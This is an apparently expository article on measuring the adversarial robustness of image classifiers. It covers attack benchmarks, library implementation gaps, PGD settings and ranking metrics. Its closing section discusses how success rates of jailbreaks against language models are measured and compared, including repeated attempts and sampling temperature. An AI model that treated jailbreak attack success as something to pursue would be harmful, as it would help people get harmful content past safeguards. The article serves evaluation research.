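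Adaptive attacks are also an imperfect measure, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Nearly all 13 defences had already passed an adaptive test by their designers, who often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Even Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% on Mixup inference because further attempts would have taken too much computation, and they expected that more work would lower the figure. A ranking of defences by such figures therefore partly reflects how much effort people put into breaking each one.

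The two sides disagree mainly about when an adaptive attack is worth the effort. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and say explicitly that it isn't the ultimate attack. A tester can run it first, add an adaptive attack, and count an input as an error if either succeeds. For deterministic, adversarially trained networks, the retests suggest that AutoAttack alone is usually good enough for ranking, since stronger attacks have tended to lower the score by only a few more points. Defences that add randomness, purify their inputs, reject some of them or interfere with gradients have done badly enough in retests that an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence of robustness. For these, the adaptive attack should preferably come from someone who didn't design the defence.

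## Comparing attacks and their implementations

The retests of published defences show that a poor attack can inflate a robustness score, but not which attack a tester should use. To find out, researchers can keep the networks and images fixed and change only the attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 attack methods this way, taking them from six software libraries and from code published by the attacks' designers.

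The benchmark was built because researchers who propose an attack usually make their own choice of test networks, measure of success and amount of computation. As a result, nearly every new attack appears to beat the older ones.

### A shared limit on computation

AttackBench uses nine networks. The five for CIFAR-10 are an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two trained with different kinds of adversarial training, and one with the k-WTA defence. The four for ImageNet are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a random 5,000 from ImageNet. For ImageNet, they left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

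Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which run the network on the image, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. Ordinary PGD needs one of each per step, so it could take about 1,000 steps. A limit on steps alone would favour attacks that do more work in each step, such as those that compute two gradients.

A software wrapper counts the passes through the network. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress.

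The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, whereas many implementations return the last one, which may be larger. For example, an attack might fool the network at step 40 with a change of 0.02 and finish at step 1,000 with a change of 0.05. The benchmark therefore measures how well the attack searches, but someone who runs the same code without the wrapper may get a worse result.

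Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need an extra procedure to find small perturbations. AttackBench runs them at a starting ε, then halves ε after a success or doubles it after a failure until it has one value that works and one that doesn't. It then narrows the gap between those values. The search tries ten values of ε, and all ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack found. It uses the sizes of these perturbations to plot a robustness curve called the lower envelope, which shows the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack at each perturbation budget. The optimality score measures how close one attack's curve comes to this envelope.

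Let $A$ be clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the envelope reaches zero. If $S$ is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and $\varepsilon_0$, and $S^*$ is the area under the envelope, then

$$\text{optimality} = 1 - \frac{S - S^*}{A\varepsilon_0 - S^*} = \frac{A\varepsilon_0 - S}{A\varepsilon_0 - S^*}$$

In the first form, the numerator is the area between the two curves. The second form is simpler to interpret, because dividing its numerator and denominator by $\varepsilon_0$ gives two average absolute drops. Optimality is therefore the average drop found by one attack divided by the average drop found by all the attacks together.

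Suppose three attacks on a network with 80% clean accuracy give the following results, with straight lines between the points.

| Attack | Accuracy at 0 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Average accuracy | Average drop | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 40% | 10% | 42.5% | 37.5 points | 0.83 |
| Q | 80% | 30% | 30% | 42.5% | 37.5 points | 0.83 |
| R | 80% | 60% | 50% | 62.5% | 17.5 points | 0.39 |
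| Envelope | 80% | 30% | 0% | 35% | 45 points | 1 |

For P, accuracy averages 60% over the first half of the range and 25% over the second, so it averages 42.5% overall. The average drop is 37.5 points, and 37.5/45 is 0.83. At 8/255 the envelope is below all three curves because every image classified correctly under one attack is misclassified under another.

P and Q have the same optimality, but at a budget of 8/255 a tester would report 10% accuracy with P and 30% with Q. A high optimality score therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of accuracy at any particular budget.

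The envelope is the best result known so far, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the attack found the true worst case. If a new attack lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 30% to 10%, the envelope's average drop would grow to 55 points. P's score would fall to 0.68, and the score of an attack that had matched the old envelope would fall from 1 to 0.82.

The envelope is probably least reliable for the k-WTA network. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, and in Croce and Hein's tests the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy the most on a k-WTA network.

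### Which attacks came closest

The score for one network is called local optimality, and the average over all networks for a dataset is called global optimality. On CIFAR-10, the attacks with the highest global optimality were σ-zero for ℓ0 (98.4%), PDPGD for ℓ1 (93.2%), DDN for ℓ2 (92.9%) and the targeted version of APGD for ℓ∞ (97.6%). The first three are minimum-norm attacks, and targeted APGD is also part of AutoAttack. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still gives a tighter bound.

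None of the winning attacks used a fixed step size, but an attack with one can score nearly as well. Under ℓ∞, the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without a random start) scored 94.6%, while one-step FGSM scored 62.9%.

A good average can hide an attack's almost complete failure on one network. The AdvLib library's version of the FAB attack scored above 96% on four of the CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ but only 0.6% on the k-WTA network, and its average across the five was about 78%.

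Some of the lower scores look wrong. The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD made a single forward pass per image and never computed a gradient. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified. Its ℓ2 optimality should be close to zero by the formula, but the published figure is 66.2%. Scores for attacks that fail on many images are therefore hard to trust.

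### The same attack in different libraries

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code and 26% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. Both versions succeeded on nearly all images when the perturbation size was unlimited, so the anomaly in the scores of failing attacks shouldn't affect this comparison. (A later summary by Cinà and colleagues credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the results for individual networks put AdvLib's version at about 81%.)

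Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original code. More starts normally make an attack stronger, but here the extra starts used up the passes that the search needed to try smaller values of ε. If one run takes 200 passes, the limit allows ten runs, which cover only two values of ε at five starts each. The 26% therefore applies to ART's default settings under this limit, and the same code might do much better with more computation.

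An evaluator who used the weaker version under these conditions would conclude that a vulnerable model was robust. On the toy network, where the known average drop is 45 points, an attack with 90.9% optimality would produce a drop of 41 points, and one with 26% optimality would produce a drop of 12. The evaluator would report an average accuracy under attack of 68%, compared with 39% for the stronger version. A rival model with the same curve would look far less robust if its developers had tested it with the stronger version.

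On ImageNet, the original APGD code did worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. This may not fully explain the gap, because the original scored 97.5% for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

No library was reliably the best. The following table shows four versions of PGD with an ℓ2 budget, all tested on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with almost the same number of passes.

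| Library | Success rate with no size limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 94.9% |
| ART | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Foolbox | 100% | 86.4% |
| AdvLib | 100% | 29.4% |

AdvLib's version passes the standard check that an attack should always succeed when perturbation size is unlimited, but it finds less than a third of the known average drop. The check can expose a broken attack but doesn't test whether an attack finds small perturbations. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. These errors are less likely to mislead a tester because a crash doesn't produce a plausible score.

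### Steps, restarts and step size

On many networks, when PGD succeeds, it usually does so within the first few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defended networks with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. The median successful attack took two or three steps.

On the images that survived, the attack often entered a cycle. Suppose a pixel may not exceed 0.60 and the step size is 0.025. The gradient may point toward a darker pixel at 0.60 and a brighter one at 0.575, so the pixel alternates between the two values. Once the whole image returns to an earlier state, PGD with a fixed step size repeats the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeat. The measured accuracy didn't change for any of the 12 networks, and the number of steps fell by about 90% or more for eight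 of them. For two others, the number of steps fell by less than 2% because long runs without a cycle were common.

An attack that enters a cycle will not succeed from that starting point, but it might from another. Doldo and colleagues measured accuracies within 1 point of RobustBench's for all but one of the ImageNet networks, but their CIFAR-100 accuracies differed from RobustBench's by up to 7 points.

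They also report that PGD often beat APGD, contrary to AttackBench's ranking. On three of seven networks, PGD left accuracy about 11 points lower than APGD did. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two attacks were within a point of each other on average when they used the same loss, so a gap this large may come more from the settings or code than from the methods.

For adversarially trained networks, extra steps and restarts often make little difference. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.23% accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network after 40 steps of PGD and 52.13% after 200. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the attack success rate but left the comparison between types of network unchanged. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 models by how far a ten-step attack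 reduced their margin, and the rankings from one start and from five starts correlated above 0.97. An attack with few steps and restarts can therefore be good enough for ranking similar models even when its absolute scores are too high, though this doesn't extend to models with gradient masking.

Step size can matter more than the number of steps. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. They had been puzzled that ten-step PGD was weaker than one-step FGSM. The table gives the average accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30, in units of each feature's standard deviation.

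| Attack | Step size | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 77.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 76.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 72.4% |
| FGSM | full budget | 71.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 67.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 67.4% |

Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD could use at most a third of the 0.30 budget, while FGSM used all of it in one step. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, saying that PGD falls short at small budgets and that ten steps of 0.01 are enough to cover 0.30. The second claim is an arithmetic mistake.

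One recommended step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps together are just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original input. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses 2.5 times that. The larger step suits a random start, because the attack may begin at one edge of the allowed range and need to cross its full width of 2ε.

More computation doesn't help an attack that is poorly suited to the model. Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on data about phishing websites. XGBoost's output changes in jumps, so small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from such small changes, left average accuracy at 98.0%, against 98.1% on clean data. Square Attack reduced average accuracy to 36.2% with 150 queries, while ZOO used 980 at each budget. In a separate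 test, raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 made no difference.

### What happens during a PGD run

The final accuracy doesn't show whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule recorded the whole attack on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule tracked the loss, the agreement between successive gradients, and the first step at which the predicted label became wrong.

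Every run used the same number of steps and the same step size relative to ε, so the experiment can't show how the score depends on either setting. Durgule considers 20 steps sufficient because the loss levelled off before the end. That is reasonable evidence that more steps from the same start would add little, but the loss also levels off when a search stops short of the highest loss it could reach.

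The paper supports its main claim, that the shape of a run's loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, with a comparison that mixes two perturbation budgets. Durgule recorded similar loss curves for the two adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.1, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, but compared them with accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves went with similar scores.

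The results for gradient agreement support the claim better. Agreement can range from −1 to 1. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the other network. At the same budget, the two networks' accuracies differed by only 2.3 points.

Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the networks most clearly. This is partly true by definition, because accuracy under attack counts the images that never fail. The measure still helps testers choose the number of steps. If many images first fail near step 20, the tester should run the attack for longer.

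### Settings to report with a score

For another tester to reproduce a robustness score, the report needs to state:

- **The attack and its loss**, including whether it is targeted.
- **The library and its version**, with any defaults that the tester changed.
- **The budget**, including the norm and the scale of the inputs. An ε of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations in the intrusion test but almost a third of the brightness range for MNIST digits.
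- **The number of steps and the step size**, together with any limit on passes or queries. The report should also say whether the attack returns its best result or its last.
- **The restarts**, including how the tester counts them. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates*, "PGD-10×5" means five starts for each of two step sizes, so it involves ten runs.
- **The inputs**, including how many there were, how the tester chose them and how they were processed. Rajhans and Khawarev used 300 examples for most attacks on tree-based models but only 120 for a more expensive one.

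## Rankings across perturbation sizes, norms and attacks

A robustness score comes from one test. Even if the settings are fully reported, someone choosing between two classifiers still needs to know whether the one that scored better would stay ahead at another perturbation budget, under another norm or against another attack.

### Curves that cross

Suppose model A's robustness curve falls in a straight line from 90% accuracy at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 10, and model B's falls in a straight line from 70% to zero at ε = 16. The curves cross near ε = 4.3, where both models have 51% accuracy. At ε = 4, A leads by 54% to 52.5%. At ε = 8, B leads by 35% to 18%. Two testers who chose these two budgets could recommend different models even if both ran perfect attacks.

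Accuracy curves measured on real networks also cross. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) compared two CIFAR-10 networks. They measured the size of a change by its root-mean-square value per pixel, where turning a black image white counts as 1. An adversarially trained network had 90.9% clean accuracy and did no better than guessing once changes reached about 0.03. Their own network had 68.4% clean accuracy but stayed above guessing until about 0.07. The curves crossed near 0.013.

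A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a root-mean-square change of 0.013 is an ℓ2 change of about 0.72. A test at the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would favour the first network, while a test at 1.0 would favour the second. Woods and colleagues say that a change of 0.013 is generally too small to see, so the crossing does not require very large perturbations.

### The area under a curve

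Using the area under the whole curve avoids having to pick a single budget. This area equals the average size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, counting inputs it already gets wrong as zero.

To see why, let $d_i$ be the smallest successful change for input $i$, out of $n$ inputs. The input adds $1/n$ to robust accuracy at every budget below $d_i$ and nothing at larger budgets. It therefore contributes a strip of height $1/n$ and length $d_i$ to the area, and the strips add up to the average:

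$$\int_0^\infty \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

The five images in the earlier example have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12, which average 0.042. Robust accuracy is 80% up to a budget of 0.01, then 60% up to 0.03, 40% up to 0.05 and 20% up to 0.12. The area under the robust accuracy curve is 0.008 + 0.012 + 0.008 + 0.014, which is also 0.042. The most robust image accounts for more than half of this area, so a few very robust inputs can have a large effect on the score. Like the measured distances, the measured area can be too large but not too small.

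B has the larger full area, 5.6 to A's 4.5. If the tester stops at ε = 8, A has the larger area, 4.32 to 4.20, even though B is far ahead at ε = 8 itself. Ranking by area therefore still depends on a choice of budget, in this case the largest one tested.

Even the full area depends on an assumption about which perturbation sizes matter. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) treat robustness as expected performance when the perturbation size is random. An ordinary area corresponds to treating every size up to some maximum as equally likely. A tester who expects mostly small perturbations should give them more weight, which would favour A.

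### Three adjusted areas

Woods and colleagues subtract the performance of a naive classifier, which has 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Their Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) is the area between the two curves. If the classifier's accuracy falls in a straight line, this area is a triangle:

$$\text{ARA} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,S\,(A - N)$$

where $A$ is clean accuracy, $N$ is the naive classifier's accuracy and $S$ is the perturbation size at which the two become equal. A classifier that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero. Of the two real networks, the one with 90.9% clean accuracy had an ARA of 0.0124 and the one with 68.4% had 0.0197.

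On ImageNet, Woods and colleagues report an ARA of 0.0053, 2.4 times the previous best. The earlier figure came from randomized smoothing, a method that provides guarantees. If it was based on guaranteed accuracy, it is a lower bound while the new figure is an upper bound, so comparing them would exaggerate the improvement.

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* divides the area by clean accuracy and by the width of the interval:

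$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)} \int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here $f(\varepsilon)$ is accuracy at budget ε, and $\varepsilon_0$ is normally zero. $R$ is then the average accuracy ratio over the interval. Like any such ratio, it has the weakness that a constant classifier scores 1. The paper also warns against comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on two classes and 10% on ten. The choice of interval also affects $R$. In the paper's FGSM experiments, with budgets up to 0.3, the accuracy of some CIFAR-10 networks rose again at large budgets as they approached guessing.

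McCoppin and colleagues argue that accuracy has no value once it is too low for the job. They give the example of a program that sorts post by reading handwriting, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the program saves. Their Expected Viable Performance (EVP) therefore counts area only while accuracy is at or above a threshold τ:

$$\text{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

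where $D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. The next table applies all these measures to A and B, with ten classes.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Accuracy at ε = 4 | 54% | 52.5% | A |
| Accuracy at ε = 8 | 18% | 35% | B |
| Area up to ε = 8 | 4.32 | 4.20 | A |
| Full area | 4.50 | 5.60 | B |
| ARA | 3.56 | 4.11 | B |
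| Clean-normalised area up to ε = 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| EVP, threshold 50% | 3.11 | 2.74 | A |
| EVP, threshold 25% | 4.15 | 4.89 | B |

McCoppin and colleagues found the same dependence on the threshold in real CIFAR-10 networks. Of four networks, the one without adversarial training ranked first at thresholds above about 95%, and the one trained at a small ℓ2 budget of 0.25 ranked first between 85% and 95%. As the threshold fell further, networks trained on larger and larger perturbations ranked first.

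EVP makes the user's requirement explicit, which I think no other row of the table does.

The drawback is a sharp cut-off. With a threshold of 71%, B would score zero, although its clean accuracy is only one percentage point below the threshold.

### Do average distances depend on the test set?

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object to averaging distances. An ambiguous image lies close to the boundary between two classes, so its distance is small even for an excellent classifier. A test set with many such images therefore has a low average distance. The objection also applies to the full area, since it equals the average distance.

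The problem is less serious for rankings, because researchers usually compare classifiers on the same test set. But Giraudon and colleagues argue that a difference between two classifiers is still weak evidence if the set happens to contain mostly easy or mostly hard images.

Their alternative adjusts for how difficult each image is. In two-class logistic regression, the distance to the boundary is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log(p/(1-p))$, divided by the length of the weight vector. If that length is 2, an image with an 88% probability for the correct class has log-odds of 2 and a distance of 1. An image with 98% has log-odds of 4 and a distance of 2. Dividing each distance by the log-odds gives 0.5 for both, so the result no longer depends on which image is in the test set.

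For deep networks, the method assumes that distance rises roughly in proportion to log-odds, and experiments by Giraudon and colleagues support this. The adjusted score also depends on how confident the classifier is. Halving the raw scores of a two-class classifier halves every log-odds and doubles the adjusted score, although no decision changes.

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes the adversarial hypervolume, the area under the curve of a model's confidence in the correct class, rather than its accuracy, against perturbation size. The score is meant to separate models whose accuracy under attack is nearly the same, including those with weak defences such as JPEG compression. Its weakness is that confidence can change without any change in which inputs an attacker can get misclassified.

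### Thirty models under four norms

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured whole robustness curves for 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per model under each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They used only minimum-norm attacks, so they didn't need a separate run for each perturbation size.

Scionis and colleagues combined these attacks into ensembles with a fixed limit on computation. The pool had seven attack methods, including their own minimum-norm version of APGD, with optional restarts and targeted runs. A program started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes through the network to whichever attack would raise AttackBench's optimality score most per extra pass. It stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, and each larger ensemble extended the smaller one. They chose the ensembles using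 17 of the models. On the other 13, average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice wasn't specific to the first 17.

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) ranks models by comparing each one with an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. For a given image, each real model has a smallest change that fools it, and the imaginary model is assigned the size of the largest of these changes. The imaginary model's curve is called the "defense frontier". A real model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

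Suppose one model has distances of 2 and 6 on two images, and another has distances of 3 and 4. The frontier has distances of 3 and 6, which average 4.5. The first model averages 4 and has a DOI of 89%, and the second averages 3.5 and has a DOI of 78%.

Every model's DOI has the same denominator, so the DOI ranks models in the same order as their average distances. Its value also depends on the other models in the pool and on the attack. Under ℓ0, one CIFAR-10 model's DOI rose from 60.8 to 64.6 when the ensemble used 12,000 passes instead of 4,000. A longer search can only reduce the model's own distances, so the frontier must have shrunk by a larger proportion. The rankings were steadier than the values, and six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset kept the same order at all three pass counts.

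### How much the order changes with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

Counting how many places a model moves in the ranking can make small differences look large. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of two points could move one of them past the other four. With only 1,000 images, sampling error could account for some of these moves. The count also doesn't show how far the budget must be from its usual value before the order changes.

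Some of the changes in rank are much too large to be noise. The table compares the rankings by AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and by DOI, using the model labels from Scionis and colleagues.

| Model | Norm used in training | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Rank | DOI under ℓ2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9% | 5 | 58.3 | 9 |
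| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4 | 7 |

C19 scores 12 points higher than C9 at the usual budget, but its area is slightly smaller because C9 scores higher at larger budgets. Whether C9 is the better choice depends on whether attackers can make changes that large.

The ℓ∞ rankings are much more stable, and the full curves add little to the standard leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models whose order changes only at perturbations above the usual ℓ∞ budget, and it was on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ranking the models by AutoAttack at 8/255 gives almost the same order as ranking them by DOI, and no model moves more than two places.

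There may be more such crossings. C6 is about a point less accurate than C4 at 8/255, but its DOI is higher (87.7 against 83.8). C6 must therefore either overtake C4 beyond 8/255 or lead it by more than 3 points on average at smaller budgets.

The new ensembles don't always improve on AutoAttack either. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was marginally stronger, reducing accuracy by 0.2 points more on average across the 13 models not used to choose the ensembles. Under ℓ2, the largest ensemble was stronger by 1.5 points on average. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

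Over whole curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, the ensembles did better than AutoAttack on most models under all three norms that AutoAttack supports. This comparison may slightly understate AutoAttack's strength. AutoAttack gives one accuracy per budget, so Scionis and colleagues joined its results at ten budgets with straight lines, which overstate accuracy wherever the real curve falls below them.

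Their pool also contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. They acknowledge that it can't properly test models with gradient masking. For such models, AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

They suggest using the ensembles to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new model without further tests. This shortcut is sensible when the gap is large, as it was in their example, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust. More passes could only lower the new model's curve, but both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve further.

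### How much the order changes with the norm

Changing the norm reorders the CIFAR-10 models far more than changing the ℓ∞ budget does. The next table gives the DOI ranks of six of the 20 models.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
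| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 66.5% at the usual ℓ∞ budget and 9.1% at the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. Models tend to do best under the norm used in their training, but this explains only part of the pattern. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ∞, C6 falls from first under ℓ∞ to tenth under ℓ2.

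Training against several norms didn't guarantee consistent rankings. C9 was trained against three norms but ranks 15th under ℓ∞. C12, the most consistent model in the table, was trained against ℓ∞ alone and never ranks above sixth.

The order changes less on ImageNet, where the same five models rank in the top five under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of them stay there under ℓ∞. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞, so the order might have changed more in a more varied group.

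### Average and worst case over several attacks

A tester who runs several attacks has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean inputs correctly, and each of two attacks makes it mislabel 30 of them. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so the average is also 70%. Worst-case accuracy counts an input as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks. It is 40% if the attacks succeed on entirely different inputs and 70% if they succeed on the same ones. A reader who sees only the accuracy under each attack can't work out the worst-case accuracy.

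How to combine results from several attacks depends on the attacker. An average is suitable when different attacks occur at known rates and nobody adapts to the classifier. If an attacker must use the same attack on every input, the relevant figure is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. An attacker who can try every attack on every input will reduce accuracy to the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under all of them.

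Tang and colleagues use the per-input worst case in RobustART. For a set of attacks $\mathbb{A}$, where $a(x_i)$ is the input after attack $a$, their Worst-Case Attack Robustness is

$$\text{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \cdot \prod_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

The product is 1 only if the classifier still gets the input right under every attack. Like their score for a single attack, WCAR counts only inputs that the classifier gets right when they are clean. WCAR is an upper bound on robustness to multiple attacks, as is any result from attacks alone, although they call it a lower bound.

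Adding other attacks to AutoAttack changed the ranking of the architectures only slightly. Under AutoAttack alone, ViTAE-S was the most robust, followed by ViT-B/32. Under the worst case over all attacks, these two swapped places, the third and fourth stayed the same, and a different architecture came fifth.

The attacks in RobustART all either limit the size of the change to the input or transfer from another model. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) includes more varied attacks, such as colour shifts, elastic warping and small spatial distortions. It tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 2,880 evaluations.

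The competitiveness ratio of Dai and colleagues, like the UAR score of Kang and colleagues, divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that adversarial training can achieve against that attack. Dai and colleagues report both the average and the minimum ratio across attacks.

Suppose a model has accuracies of 60%, 45% and 5% under three attacks, and the best achievable accuracies are 75%, 60% and 50%. Dividing each accuracy by the best achievable one gives ratios of 80%, 75% and 10%. The average of 55% looks respectable, but the model can hardly resist the third attack, as the minimum of 10% shows. Dai and colleagues found this pattern in practice, where existing defences had made progress on average but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

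Their worst case is also milder than Tang and colleagues'. It uses the single attack that does the most damage over the whole test set. In the example with 100 inputs, this would give 70%, even when only 40 inputs survive both attacks. An attacker who could choose a method for each image might therefore do more damage.

Dai and colleagues also measure how suddenly robustness drops, using a stability constant. This is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty between an attack used in training and another of similar difficulty. If the largest such change is a fall from 50% to 40% when difficulty rises by 0.02, the constant is 0.10/0.02 = 5. A low value means that accuracy falls only slightly when an attack slightly exceeds the training budget. The constant complements the competitiveness ratio, because a model that is equally bad under every attack would also be perfectly stable.

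### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also repeat one attack, for example against a randomized classifier. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The calculation requires the chance to be the same for every input. Attempts are often far from independent because some inputs are much easier to attack than others. These three cases have the same average success rate for a single attempt:

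| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 5% | 40% |
| 10% on half the inputs, none on the rest | 5% | 33% |
| Certain on one input in 20, none on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Different starts of PGD can succeed on largely the same images. Going from one start to 20 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network only from 91.8% to 89.3%. If each start had an independent 8.2% chance of causing an error on each image, 20 starts would have lowered accuracy to about 18%.

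Repeated attempts matter particularly for language models, whose answers usually vary from run to run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the success rates of jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with harmful requests. The study tested 100 such requests at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests became much more spread out. The single-attempt average hides most of this change, which affects how much an attacker gains by trying again.

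### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. In their hypothetical example, one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first succeeded more often in those tests, but it isn't necessarily the better attack.

Suppose the 65% is the share of requests broken by at least one of ten attempts, and the 40% is the share broken by a single attempt. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed 65% of the time. The apparent winner would then be a quarter as likely to succeed on a single try. A larger sample wouldn't fix this kind of mistake, which Chouldechova and colleagues compare to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

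They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. To define each quantity, the tester must state what counts as success, which kinds of request the test represents, what the attacker may do, and how repeated attempts combine into one result. Changing any of these between two tests can change the rate even if the models are equally safe.

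The second condition, measurement validity, is that the measured rates accurately reflect those quantities. An image classifier's answer is easy to check against the correct label, but for a jailbreak, a person or program has to judge whether the answer is really harmful, and that judgment can be wrong.

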